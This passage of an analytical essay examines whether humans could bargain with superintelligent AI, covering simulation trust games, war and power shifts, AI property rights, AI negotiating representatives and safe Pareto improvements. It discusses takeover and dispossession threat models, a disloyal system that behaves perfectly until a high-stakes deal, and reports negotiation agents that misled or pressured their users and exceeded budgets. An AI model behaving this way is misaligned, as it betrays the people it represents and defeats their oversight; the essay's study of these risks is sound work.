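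When simulation gets cheaper, the AI defects less often, while Alice simulates no more often than before. If simulation costs $1,000, the AI defects only 1% of the time. Above $20,000, simulation no longer helps. Even when simulation is cheap, both players can stay in the old equilibrium, where Alice expects the AI to defect and walks away without checking.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this result is quite general. Apart from some games with ties, sufficiently cheap simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. They also describe games where simulation doesn't help both:

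- **The players' interests are directly opposed.** If one player wins by guessing the other's number, simulation can help only the guesser.
- **The simulated player can exploit the simulator's flexibility.** In one game, the simulator normally gets 2 points and the other player 1. But a player who knows that the simulator will adapt can commit to a stubborn action, which reverses these payoffs.
- **The simulated player needs privacy.** Two people could start a business that would be worth 100 to each of them. One then protects their savings with a four-letter password. If the other can predict the password, they can steal the money, so the first person refuses to start the business and both lose.

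The password game illustrates a danger of letting a superintelligence predict people. If it could predict them well enough to trust them, it would also know how to get past their defences. In the game, the person at risk can at least decline the partnership.

Alice's position isn't realistic for humans facing a superintelligence either, because she learns exactly what the AI will do and the AI can't react to the test. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the first assumption by letting the simulator learn how likely the AI is to cooperate, but not what it will do this time.

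In their version of the trust game, cooperation gives each player $20,000, betrayal moves $100,000 from Alice to the AI's owner, Bob, and simulation costs $2,000. Bob can submit an AI that cooperates just over five sixths of the time. If Alice simulates it, she still does slightly better on average by trusting it than by walking away, but she gains less than the $2,000 she spent. So she has no reason to simulate, and cooperation breaks down.

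Simulation can help again if Alice can trust the AI partially, risking $25,000 for a gain of $10,000. If the AI cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she prefers partial trust, which gives Bob less. He therefore has reason to keep its cooperation rate at about 88%, where full trust is worth about $5,900 to Alice and simulation pays for itself. This works only if the AI can't tell how much Alice has trusted it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning only the probabilities of the AI's actions never helps when the AI can see the other player's move before acting. A superintelligence would probably know whether people had released it or given it one small task, so extending trust gradually might reveal little about how it would act if released.

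### Keeping promises without reading minds

In the 2022 discussion, a participant objected that humans could cooperate with AI systems for the same varied reasons that they cooperate with each other. People rarely know exactly how someone else makes decisions. They often rely on arrangements, such as courts and repeated dealings, that leave people worse off if they break a promise than if they keep it.

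Collateral works the same way. In the first trust game, the company could leave $130,000 with someone both sides trust, who would give it to Alice if the AI defected. The company would then get $20,000 by defecting and $25,000 by cooperating, so Alice could trust it without simulating anything. Dividing power can also make promises credible. Lenders have more reason to trust a government that needs the consent of a legislature and the courts to cancel its debts than a ruler who can cancel them alone.

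Deposits and divided powers, like courts, work only if the promise-breaker can't overpower or replace the people who enforce them. Divided powers have the additional problem that an AI able to copy itself could supply its own helpers, whereas a person who wants to seize power needs help from many others, who may refuse. One possible answer is Hanson's hope that AI systems' own laws would also protect people.

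### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

Goldstein examines what might prevent peaceful bargains between humans and AI systems roughly as powerful as humans. He excludes much stronger systems, comparing a conflict with them to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. His analysis therefore applies to a period before superintelligence, when people might still establish rules that both sides had reason to obey.

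Because war destroys resources, there is normally a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. One obstacle is an information failure, in which they disagree about who would win. Suppose they are dividing 100 units and war would destroy 20. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning the remaining 80, each expects 56 from war. Together they would need at least 112 units, so no division can satisfy both.

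Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI systems. Test scores are a poor way to predict an AI's chances in a war, and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Humans and AI systems might also analyse the same evidence differently, and many people might refuse to believe that AI systems could be anything other than obedient tools. Both sides would also have reason to bluff.

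Another obstacle is a shift in power. Suppose humans and an AI have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year, and war now would destroy a fifth of both. Humans have a 70% chance of winning now but will have only a 10% chance next year. By fighting now, they expect 0.7 × 160 = 112 units. If they wait, the AI can give them only 8 units next year, which is all they could expect from fighting then. Even if it gives them all 100 units this year, they end up with 108, which is less than they expect from fighting now.

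Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 120 units in total and the AI 80. But the AI can't credibly promise to be generous once it is stronger. This problem can cause war even if both sides know exactly how strong they are and will become. Reading the AI's decision procedure might solve it, but only if the AI could bind its future self and humans could verify that it had. Some compromises would themselves shift power. For instance, an AI that accepts an off switch has less bargaining power afterwards.

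Goldstein expects sudden jumps in AI abilities to make this worse, and suggests limiting how fast those abilities grow. He also wants better measurements of what AI systems can do, so that the two sides are less likely to disagree about who would win.

The third obstacle, a lack of focal points, makes it hard to keep a war limited. A focal point is an obvious place to stop that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Both sides are better off holding back, but each holds back only if it expects the other to. Human enemies can spare each other's civilians and cities. AI systems may have neither, and their datacentres may be inside human cities. Without comparable targets on each side, even tit for tat is hard to apply.

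Goldstein suggests creating such parallels deliberately. AI systems could have their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or humans and AI systems could publish lists that match each human city with a cluster of AI computers. He also suggests AI systems could take part in democratic institutions, because democracies rarely fight each other. These ideas might help parties of similar strength restrain themselves, but a much stronger AI could ignore the lists and leave its territory.

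### Giving AI systems property rights

In 2024, Peter Salib and Goldstein proposed giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They argue that without such rights, humans and AI systems with different goals are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting means permanently disempowering or destroying the other side. With these rights, humans and AI systems could make many small deals over a long period. An AI that attacked people would lose the profits from future trade, so neither side would have to read the other's mind.

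Salib argues that AI systems could gain from hiring people even if, as a common objection holds, AI will eventually do every job better. The argument uses the economic idea of comparative advantage, which says that what matters for trade is what each party gives up to do a job. Suppose an AI wants to find prime numbers and has a limited number of chips. In one day, a chip can either find primes worth 100 units to the AI or run a robot that maintains the AI's servers. If a person will do the maintenance in return for a vaccine that costs the AI 1 unit to make, the AI gains 99 units by hiring the person, even if the robot would do the job better.

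A critic replied that this assumes AI workers are scarce, although companies could manufacture more of them. If another chip and robot could do the day's maintenance for half a unit, the AI would no longer pay a person 1 unit for it. As AI workers became cheaper, human wages could fall below what people need to live. People might still find work that customers value because a human does it, but AI systems might not want to buy it.

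Salib accepts that mutually beneficial trade could end, though he expects it to last much longer than most people assume. He thinks the outcome depends largely on which resource AI systems run short of. If they mainly need chips, and can get energy from space almost as cheaply as on Earth, people might do well. If covering the planet with solar panels is by far the cheapest way to get what they need, people may be doomed.

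The critic also pointed out that AI systems might respect human property only until they could safely take it. By then, trade could have given them the resources to make a takeover more certain to succeed. He suggested giving property rights only to the first such systems and perhaps limiting how much they could own. But someone would still have to enforce those limits once the systems were stronger than any human government.

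## AI representatives acting for humans

Humans may not have to read any code themselves if an AI representative can do it for them. For a representative to get people into a deal between superintelligences, four things have to be true:

1. The representative wants what its principals, the people it acts for, want.
2. The principals can know this, at least well enough to risk relying on it.
3. The other systems can verify the representative and its authority to commit its principals.
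4. The representative brings enough power to be worth including.

The arrangement fails if any step in it fails. For example, a system that secretly aims to make paperclips might be powerful and easy for other superintelligences to verify, and it could sign a deal in humanity's name that leaves people with nothing.

### Trust without reading

Yudkowsky replied to Drexler that people who understood AI systems well enough to join their deals could simply build a cooperative one. This argument leads to a regress when applied to an AI representative. People want a representative because they can't verify AI systems, but they would have to verify the representative too. If they can, they have already solved the hard problem of verifying an AI system, and otherwise they have added another system they can't trust.

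This objection works well against a plan to get safety by setting untrusted systems against each other, but less well against using an AI representative, because people may not get to choose how many superintelligences exist. Suppose one company builds a system it knows is loyal, while other companies and governments build nineteen that aren't. Something still has to deal with those nineteen on people's behalf, and the loyal system is the obvious candidate.

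People also may not need to read an AI representative's code to trust it. They already rely on lawyers without knowing everything their lawyers think. They judge a lawyer by training and past conduct, and they limit what the lawyer may do alone.

A representative's track record is good evidence only about similar deals. If it has completed 1,000 deals without betraying its principals, and future deals resemble those, the principals can be 95% confident that it would betray them in fewer than 0.3% of cases. But a deal that divides up the world's resources doesn't resemble the others. A disloyal system that plans ahead would have behaved perfectly all 1,000 times, because cheating over a small sum would have ruined its chance to cheat over everything. Good behaviour in training has the same weakness as evidence of loyalty, as Christiano accepts.

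Narrower tasks avoid some of this problem, because people don't have to trust a system's motives when they can check its work. They could ask a representative to prove that a rival's program will keep an agreement, then run the proof through a simple checker such as Lean. The checker would reject a false proof, even from a disloyal representative. But people would still have to understand what had been proved, and much of bargaining can't be checked this way, such as whether a quarter of the resources was the best share they could have got.

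Yudkowsky's reply concerns only whether people can know that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it shares the goals of the people it is supposed to serve. A system could be aligned without anyone being able to confirm it, and people would then have to bet on whether it is. Suppose they would get 25 units with an aligned representative, nothing with a misaligned one and 5 with none. They should appoint the system if they think the chance that it is aligned is above 20%.

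Soares's argument about the AI in the box doesn't rule out this bet. His paperclip AI breaks its promise because keeping it would leave it with fewer paperclips, whereas a loyal representative doesn't want to betray anyone, even if people inspected it badly. But the bet makes sense only if developers have a realistic chance of producing a loyal system. Yudkowsky expects them to fail, for reasons he gives elsewhere in his list, and readers who disagree have much less reason to accept the regress.

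### AI agents that bargain for people

AI agents already negotiate for people on a small scale. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which 69 of its employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the agents then traded without asking anyone to approve a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Most were satisfied, although one agent bought a snowboard identical to one that the person it represented already had.

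Anthropic also secretly ran versions of the market in which each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. It sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku got $38 for the same bicycle from the same buyer. The participants hardly noticed, rating the average Opus deal 4.05 and the average Haiku deal 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference, so people with weaker agents couldn't make up for the disadvantage with tougher instructions.

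*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between older models that haggled over electronics, vehicles and houses. Weak sellers earned 9.5% less on average than a strong seller when facing a strong buyer. Weak buyers paid a strong seller about 2% more than a strong buyer did. Some agents also ignored their instructions. The worst, a small Qwen model, agreed to pay more than its user's budget in nearly 12% of cases.

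Capability affects how much the two sides gain together, as well as how they divide it. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargaining for firms in a supply chain reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains. The strongest group of models captured 98.9% of those gains and the weakest 91.0%. Model capability accounted for about two thirds of the variation in efficiency that the experiment's design produced.

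These experiments make representation look workable, but the differences in ability were small compared with the gap between a human and a superintelligence, and the stakes were too low to give anyone much reason to cheat. If people can trust only a fairly simple representative, it may be far less capable than the systems it negotiates with, and people may not notice how badly it does.

### Approving the terms

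One safeguard is to make the representative ask the people it acts for before it agrees to anything. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested this in 11,200 negotiations with eight models. They compared agents that had only a written description of what their user wanted with agents that could consult the user throughout and needed the user's consent to close the deal. Involving the user raised that side's payout by 13.7% on average. About half of this gain came from a conversation at the start, and the whole gain disappeared when the user only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

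However, in 14.3% of the games with a user, the agent misled or pressured that user. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another told its user that it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. This behaviour wasn't associated with higher payouts, so it looks more like a fault than a tactic. A language model played the users, and real people might catch more or fewer of these errors. But the users saw only what their agents told them, and people would be in much the same position if they relied on a representative to explain a deal between superintelligences. They could appoint a second AI to check the representative's reports, but the two AIs might make a deal of their own, as in Yudkowsky's example of the designer and the checker.

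Human approval also takes time. The agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* took about three rounds to agree. If people needed a week to consider each offer, the same negotiation would last three weeks, or one week if they approved only the final terms. Suppose each day of delay reduces the deal's value to the other systems by 0.1%. Three weeks would then reduce it by about 2%, and those systems would wait only if including humans was worth more to them than that. They might also finish a deal without humans in the meantime.

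People could avoid the delay by approving a range of terms in advance, for example any deal that leaves them Earth and at least 10% of everything else. The representative could then accept an offer at once. But if the other systems can read this mandate, they have no reason to offer more than 10%. Zhu and colleagues saw a small version of this when buyer agents revealed their budgets. Sellers raised their prices towards the budget, and some buyers paid more than the listed retail price. If the mandate is secret, the other systems can't tell whether the representative is allowed to agree. Cryptography may solve this problem, since a system can prove that a number lies within a range without revealing the limits.

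### Authority that others can rely on

Before other AI systems can rely on an AI that represents humans, they have to verify its decision procedure, which is as hard as verifying any other AI system. They also have to know that the people it represents can't undo its agreements. If those people can replace it, the other systems can rely on its promises only until they do. Dai raised the same difficulty for mergers in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. But if people give up the power to replace their representative, they lose their main protection against having chosen badly.

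It might be enough for people to give the representative control of particular assets, such as a group of datacentres, and let it commit only those. It could do so with a short program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that others can inspect and test a program that an agent submits on someone's behalf, even if the model that wrote it is unreadable. This would work for a one-time transfer of assets, but not for a promise about how eight billion people and their governments will behave for the next century, because no program controls their behaviour.

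Giving AI representatives binding authority also brings back the race to commit. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes this danger. Two loyal representatives whose code is readable can still lock in incompatible demands and leave the people they represent in conflict.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Principals can reduce this danger through the instructions they give. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) describes two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts more than its own. Each commission can send the army to demand the desert, or keep the army at home and give the desert up. Country A's payoff comes first.

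| | B demands | B gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| A gives it up | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both leaders demand the desert, their countries fight a devastating war. The countries would be safer without armies, since two unarmed leaders who make the same demand don't start a war, and each country gets a payoff of 1. But a country with an army can invade one without, so neither commission will choose to disarm.

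Both countries therefore give their commissions new instructions. The commissions may not raise an army, and can only send an unarmed leader to demand the desert or give it up. They must also treat incompatible demands by the two leaders as being as bad as a war, with a payoff of −3 each. The commissions now face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have avoided a war, nothing changes. If they would have gone to war, the two leaders make incompatible demands instead, and each country actually gets 1 rather than −3.

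Neither country had to predict what its commission would do. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as they would be if they told their representatives to do their best in the original game. In one equilibrium of this example, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1, and they would still help if war were much more or much less likely.

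Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The instructions also have to be public and binding, and each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise one country could keep its army and invade. The principals therefore need to read the instructions, which can be short, but not the representatives' minds. They still have to trust that a representative will treat a harmless clash as if it were a war, because one that didn't would demand the desert every time.

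In some games, one principal can make both principals better off by acting alone. Suppose two robots share a resource, and the robot in charge guards it closely because the other would steal from it. If the second robot's owner credibly rules out theft, the first robot can stop guarding it and both owners gain.

Researchers have since looked for versions that require less or achieve more. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses commitments that others can verify after the fact, so nobody has to read code in advance. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), the players first play a game with tokens, and its outcome determines what they really do and who pays whom. In one example, two players each choose to dare or swerve. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other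 gets 1. The token game turns every payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays the same. The players face the same choice as before, but no outcome is worse for either of them and most are better.

The extra points come from an option that player 2 would never choose alone, which is to concede and get 0 while player 1 gets 8. If player 1's token is "dare" and player 2's is "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 transfers 3 points to player 2 in return. They end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1.

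Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested randomly generated games and found that allowing payments made such improvements much more common. But a game often has several, and the players have to agree on one. Payments tend to make agreement harder because they let the players argue about how to divide the gains.

The more serious limit for humans is that each side is guaranteed only to do no worse than it would have done anyway. If people would have lost everything in the original game, an agreement that leaves them with nothing still counts as safe. Safe Pareto improvements could prevent a war between a human representative and a superintelligence that are strong enough to hurt each other, but they don't give a weak party a larger share.

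### A share through one system's goals

People might benefit even without appointing an AI to represent them. Suppose three AI systems build a joint successor. A wants paperclips, B wants staples, and C wants people to do well, although nobody appointed it. The successor maximises a weighted average of the three goals, each scored from 0 for no success to 1 for complete success. A and B have equal weights, and C's weight depends on its bargaining power.

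As in the earlier example of paperclips and staples, A and B value a share *x* of all resources at √*x*. C's goal has two versions. The ambitious version is to have as many flourishing people as possible, and C also values a share *x* at √*x*. The modest version is to look after the people who already exist. A share of 0.1% achieves this completely, and smaller shares achieve part of it, in proportion to the square root of the share.

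| C's weight | Share for people, expensive goal | Share for people, cheap goal | Success of the cheap goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 33% | 0.1% | complete |
| 10% | 2.4% | 0.1% | complete |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.1% | complete |
| 0.01% | 0.000002% | 0.002% | 14% |

The successor moves resources around until no transfer would raise the weighted average. If the goal needs many resources, each system's share is proportional to the square of its weight, so a system with a small weight gets a share much smaller than its weight. At a weight of 1%, people get 0.01² ÷ (0.01² + 2 × 0.495²), or about 0.02%. If the goal needs few resources, the first 0.1% advances it so much that the successor achieves it completely whenever C's weight is above about 0.07%.

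The difference is even larger if all three systems value each additional unit as much as the last. The successor then gives nothing to the resource-intensive goal at any weight below one third, but still fully achieves the goal that needs few resources at any weight above about 0.05%.

C's weight depends on bargaining as well as on its share of power, however. C will accept any deal that it prefers to a fight. If it has a 1% chance of winning a fight, A and B could offer it slightly more than 1% of what it wants, even if it wants very little. Fully achieving C's goal would take only about 0.05% of all resources from each of A and B, so they have little reason to bargain that hard, but the weighted average doesn't prevent them from doing so.

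Leaving people the 0.1% they need might also be a bigger sacrifice for A and B than the table suggests. That share includes Earth, where the systems' factories would be and where any expansion into space would have to start, so leaving it alone could delay A and B by years. And because C acts on its own idea of what is good for people, they would have no way to object if C was wrong.

Humans could improve their position by backing C with their own resources before it bargains. If this raised C's weight from 1% to 10%, humans' share under the expensive goal would grow from 0.02% to 2.4%. They would have to do this while they still controlled something the other systems needed, and before they could be sure of C's true goals.

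## Whether legibility would decide who is included

People could win a share of the future by backing a system that values them, or by holding something the other systems need. Neither route requires anybody to read a human mind. This casts doubt on premise 4, that legibility decides in practice who counts as a party to an agreement. Legibility is how far others can tell from an agent's inner workings what it will do. Premise 5, that outsiders lose what they have, needs separate testing, because an agent can stay outside an agreement and still keep its property.

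### A readable party that gets nothing

Legibility is not enough to get a party into a deal. CooperateBot is as legible as a program can be, but PrudentBot defects against it because PrudentBot cooperates only with conditional cooperators.

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot with an example in which you have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak. Cold viruses almost never do this. On paper, you and the virus are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the virus always cooperates, but nobody would feel obliged to repay it by infecting a few friends. They add in a footnote that one might negotiate with the virus if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. Its behaviour would then depend on yours, even though it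 would be no easier to read.

Unlike CooperateBot, most people would punish a betrayal if they could. But if a superintelligence can read that people intend to retaliate and knows that they would fail, their intention gives it no reason to cooperate. Being readable therefore helps people only if their response would matter to the superintelligence.

### An opaque party worth paying

Suppose two AI systems face a third party that neither can read. It has a weapon that would destroy 30 units of their resources, and it offers not to use the weapon if they give it one unit a year for ten years. The systems can hand over each unit only if the weapon has stayed unused, so they mostly need to watch what the third party does. If they think there is a 10% chance that it will fire anyway, accepting the offer would lose them at most 10 + 3 = 13 units on average. If they attack instead, with an 80% chance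 that the weapon goes off, they would lose 24 on average. They should accept the offer, even though they understand nothing about how the third party decides.

The argument on the other side has a similar condition. *If Anyone Builds It* describes two AI systems that agree to respect each other's property and have no need to treat Earth's resources as belonging to people, "if the humans are not much of a threat". This condition is about strength. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that it will hold, and it probably would once the systems were far enough ahead. Until then, people might be able to reach an agreement with them without being legible at all.

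Small exchanges can work without verification if the two sides can talk and each can see that it got what it was promised. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), cites Katja Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them. Ants could clean pipes, for example, if people could explain the job and the wages. AI systems can talk to humans, so this obstacle doesn't apply to them.

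### A human mind run as software

A harder case is a human mind that is itself a program, made by scanning a brain in enough detail to run the same mind on a computer. The economist Robin Hanson, on The Jim Rutt Show, estimates that such minds would typically run about 1,000 times as fast as ours and could copy themselves. At that speed, a week's deliberation would take about ten minutes.

Other systems could run a copy of the emulated person and see how it responded to an offer, which is how the ε-grounded FairBot reads its opponents. They probably couldn't prove much about the copy, because a scanned brain would be at least as tangled as a trained network. The emulated person would be no better at understanding a superintelligence than before, though they would have more time to try. Premise 4 treats being readable and being able to read others as one ability, but scanning would improve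 only the first.

A brain emulation would be easier to read than a person, but also easier to manipulate. A rival with a copy could test thousands of offers and threats on it, then use the one that worked. Whether the emulation was included in a deal would depend at least as much on what it owned, and on whether its owner could keep copies from rivals, as on its readability.

People might not accept it as one of their own either. Hanson once asked his undergraduates how they would treat him if he chose to become a robot, and they said he should lose all human privileges. They judged him by what he was made of and didn't need to know how he made decisions, though his values presumably would not have changed.

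### What it costs to leave people out

Some invented numbers show where legibility matters and where it doesn't. This is an illustration, not an estimate. Two AI systems have 100 units to divide. They can dispossess humans at a cost of *k* units, which covers the fighting and the damage. Or they can include humans, which costs them the humans' share *s* plus *v* units for enforcement, meaning the cost of checking that people keep their side and of coping when they don't. Exclusion pays only if

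*k* < *s* + *v*.

Legibility changes only *v*. The table takes *k* = 5, so the systems keep 95 units if they dispossess humans.

| Humans' share *s* | Enforcement *v* | Systems keep if they include humans | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 97 | include |
| 1 | 10 | 89 | dispossess |
| 20 | 0 | 80 | dispossess |

In the first two rows, people ask for the same share and are equally hard to rob, so the difference comes entirely from how easily the systems can check on them. Premise 4 describes this situation. In the last row, people are perfectly legible and policing them takes no resources, but they hold so much that the systems dispossess them anyway.

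Legibility therefore decides whether humans are included only when *k* lies between *s* and *s* + *v*. If *k* were 30, as with the party that had a weapon, the systems would include humans in all three rows. If *k* were 0.5, they would include humans in none, and no improvement in human legibility would help. *k* is likely to fall as the systems become more powerful, so the period in which legibility could get humans included might be short.

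Even within that period, the assumption that legibility changes only *v* is optimistic, because predictable people are also easier to rob, as in the password game. Suppose greater legibility cut *v* from 10 to 2 but also cut *k* from 5 to 2. Including humans would then take 3 units, while dispossessing them would take only 2.

### Hanson's argument from shared law

Hanson, in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), gives a reason to think that robots would lose more by dispossessing people than it seems. He compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A pensioner has few skills to sell, so he cares whether the locals respect property and doesn't survey their values before moving. Hanson thought that if robots kept the peace with people by the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" in whatever strange world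 the robots made.

Hanson urged people to put their effort into creating and preserving such a law, but he didn't predict that AI systems would keep it. A reader replied that the law would also have to stop power from becoming centralised, since rulers with enough power have usually ignored the law.

Assadi gives a reason for AI systems to respect human property. The rest of the United States could seize Alaska's wealth, which he estimates at roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to allow it and would win a civil war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks they refrain mainly because a seizure would make everyone else's property unsafe. AI systems that robbed humans would face the same risk, since any of them could be robbed next.

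In the illustration, *k* includes the effect of this fear. If robbing humans led the two systems to spend 20 units guarding against each other, *k* would rise from 5 to 25, and including humans would be the better choice for the systems in every row of the table.

When humans own little, even a small fear of being the next victim could be enough to deter AI systems from taking it. Suppose humans own *h* of the world's 100 units and twenty equally strong systems own the rest. If the systems take the human share and split it, each ends up with 5 units instead of (100 − *h*)/20. But if doing so creates a new risk, with probability *p*, that a given system will be next and lose everything, that system can expect only 5(1 − *p*) units. It therefore gains only if *p* is below *h*/100. A 1% chance of being next cancels the gain if humans own 1% of everything, but the chance has to reach 20% if they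 own 20%.

### Wei Dai's reply

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes Hanson's passage about retirement and rejects it. If AI systems can merge, they won't need law among themselves, so Dai thinks working to preserve human law for the AI era would probably be wasted effort. He also objects that humanity could survive in retirement and still lose almost everything it might have gained from the universe.

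In the illustration, a merged system has no partner to alarm. The extra 20 units disappear and *k* falls back to 5.

This is a good reply if the merger is complete. It is less persuasive about the time before the merger, when each system still has to decide whether to trust the others with a joint successor. Assadi points out that a party might hide a back door in the successor, and that less sophisticated parties might be unable to inspect it. Systems worried about this would have reason to keep some ordinary law, if only as a fallback. Dai himself thought some kinds of mergers might stop at two groups, which would still need rules for dealing with each other.

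Hanson and Dai mostly disagree about premise 2. The better AI systems can verify one another or build something they all trust, the less they need a law that also happens to protect people.

### Could readable code mark the line?

Even AI systems that stay separate and need laws could write laws that cover only themselves. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that other AI systems would not see an AI that took people's property as a thief, just as a man's neighbours don't see him as a thief when he takes eggs from a hen in his barn. The neighbours aren't alarmed, because everyone knows that the rule about hens will never apply to people.

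Whether that holds for AI systems depends on how secure the line between members and outsiders is. "Readable by the others" is a poor criterion because readability comes in degrees. Among twenty systems, the most capable can probably read the least capable, but not the other way round. If only good readers count as members, the weakest system is the next at risk of exclusion after humans, and so is any system that expects more capable ones to appear next year. Assadi similarly argues that a rule protecting only systems with superhuman skill at coordinating is hard to use if many kinds of AI exist with different levels of that skill.

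The line between AI and human is sharper, though emulated people would blur it. Assadi doubts that it would be the natural one. If AI systems develop gradually and work in organisations alongside people, he thinks coalitions are as likely to include both as to divide along that line. He compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon is far better at coordinating, but both are subject to the same law and Amazon doesn't confiscate his cart. He also thinks that denying AI systems any rights would make the line between them and humans more salient.

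The systems might secure any boundary between who is included and who is left out by writing it into their programs. As Barasz and colleagues note, a program can reward or punish any feature of another program's code, however arbitrary. Each system could adopt a rule to respect the property of every system that has the same rule, and commit never to narrow that rule. If they could all verify that the others had done this, robbing humans would not make any system fear for its own property, and Assadi's argument would fail.

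But in that case the verified commitment protects the members, and membership could be defined in almost any way. The same programs could just as reliably protect every party with a human body. Reading code would let the systems trust each other to respect a membership rule, but it wouldn't determine which rule to choose, so they would again have to compare *k* with *s* + *v*.

The systems would also need to be very sure that the commitment would hold. In the example with twenty systems, if humans own 1% of everything, each system has to be more than 99% confident that nobody will move the line later. Assadi doubts that sharing weights would achieve this, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and research so far is consistent with his doubt.

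His argument also assumes that AI systems will first spend years holding property and making contracts under human law, so that they would lose something by abandoning that law. In January 2026 he put the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion at 5–10%. Anyone who thinks one is much more likely should expect human law to constrain the first superintelligences less.

*If Anyone Builds It* predicts that humans would lose control in any case. It imagines a city founded on the principle that mice make all the big decisions, by running over a board with the options written on it, and that most property must be used for the mice's benefit. Few people would bet on the mice still being in charge years later, though nobody could say on what day the arrangement would end. Knowing perfectly how the mice make decisions wouldn't change that forecast.

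### Outside the deal, but not dispossessed

The systems could also leave people alone without making any agreement with them. They would give up the humans' share *s* and put up with whatever trouble people caused, *u*, but they would not have to spend *v* on enforcement. With *k* = 5, *s* = 1 and *u* = 1, they would lose 2 units, which is less than they would lose through dispossession, or through inclusion in the first two rows of the table. Humans would be outside the deal and would still have everything they started with, but they would have no guarantee of keeping it. If the systems grew stronger and *k* dropped to 1, the systems would lose less by taking what people had.

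Conquerors have often stopped well short of taking everything. Assadi notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands through British rule until 1948, and that not even the Mongols or the conquistadors seized all the property of the peoples they conquered. His clearest case of near-total loss is nineteenth-century Tasmania. The colonists found no native authorities to negotiate with, killed many of the inhabitants in a brief war and removed the survivors to a penal colony. He concludes that AI systems would be most dangerous to people if a powerful and sharply separate AI society suddenly met human society.

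A treaty doesn't guarantee safety either. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States and had taken up the farming that Thomas Jefferson's policy encouraged. Andrew Jackson's administration still took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. According to Assadi, this hurt the United States because other tribes then found it harder to take American offers seriously, but by then the Cherokee had already lost their land.

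These cases make premise 5 look too strong as a general rule about outsiders, but they are less reassuring about humans and superintelligences. A conquered farmer who loses nine tenths of the land may survive on the rest, but people need a whole planet to keep its air and stay within a narrow range of temperatures. If AI systems covered Earth with factories, people could die even if no one had decided to take everything from them. Premise 5 then depends mostly on whether the systems want to use Earth itself, and hardly at all on who is party to their agreements.

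### The European powers and their allies

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, answered Hanson with a historical comparison in the discussion under Dai's post. European powers fought each other constantly and still divided much of the world among themselves more or less peacefully. He imagines a prophet in a Native American tribe who reasons as Hanson does. The prophet argues that whatever laws the Europeans use among themselves will benefit the tribe too, so it should register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power. The prophet would have been disastrously wrong. Kokotajlo expects something similar from several AGIs, which might compete furiously, or even fight, and still cut humans out of any settlement, as European powers often did with their native allies.

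One reply in that discussion was that these powers coordinated well against outsiders but never achieved peace among themselves. Elsewhere, a critic of this kind of analogy objected that colonisation was mainly a race between rivals who cooperated very little. He added that some tribes did much better than others depending on which side they chose, but he didn't claim that colonised peoples generally ended up better off.

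Kokotajlo's comparison is good evidence that rivalry among the strong doesn't protect the weak, but it provides no evidence that legibility decides who is included. Britain and France could not read each other's minds, and they repeatedly broke agreements with each other. They had similar weapons, diplomats who knew each other and a shared body of law, and any of these could explain why they settled with each other without consulting their allies.

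### The standard of civilization

Nineteenth-century international law had a membership test that resembles legibility more closely. European jurists held that only "civilized" states could be full members of international society. Gerrit Gong's *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society* (1984) reconstructs the requirements. A state had to protect life, liberty and property, especially those of foreigners. It needed a reasonably efficient bureaucracy, working courts and permanent diplomatic channels, and it had to follow international law, including the laws of war. It also had to conform to European norms, which ruled out polygamy, for instance.

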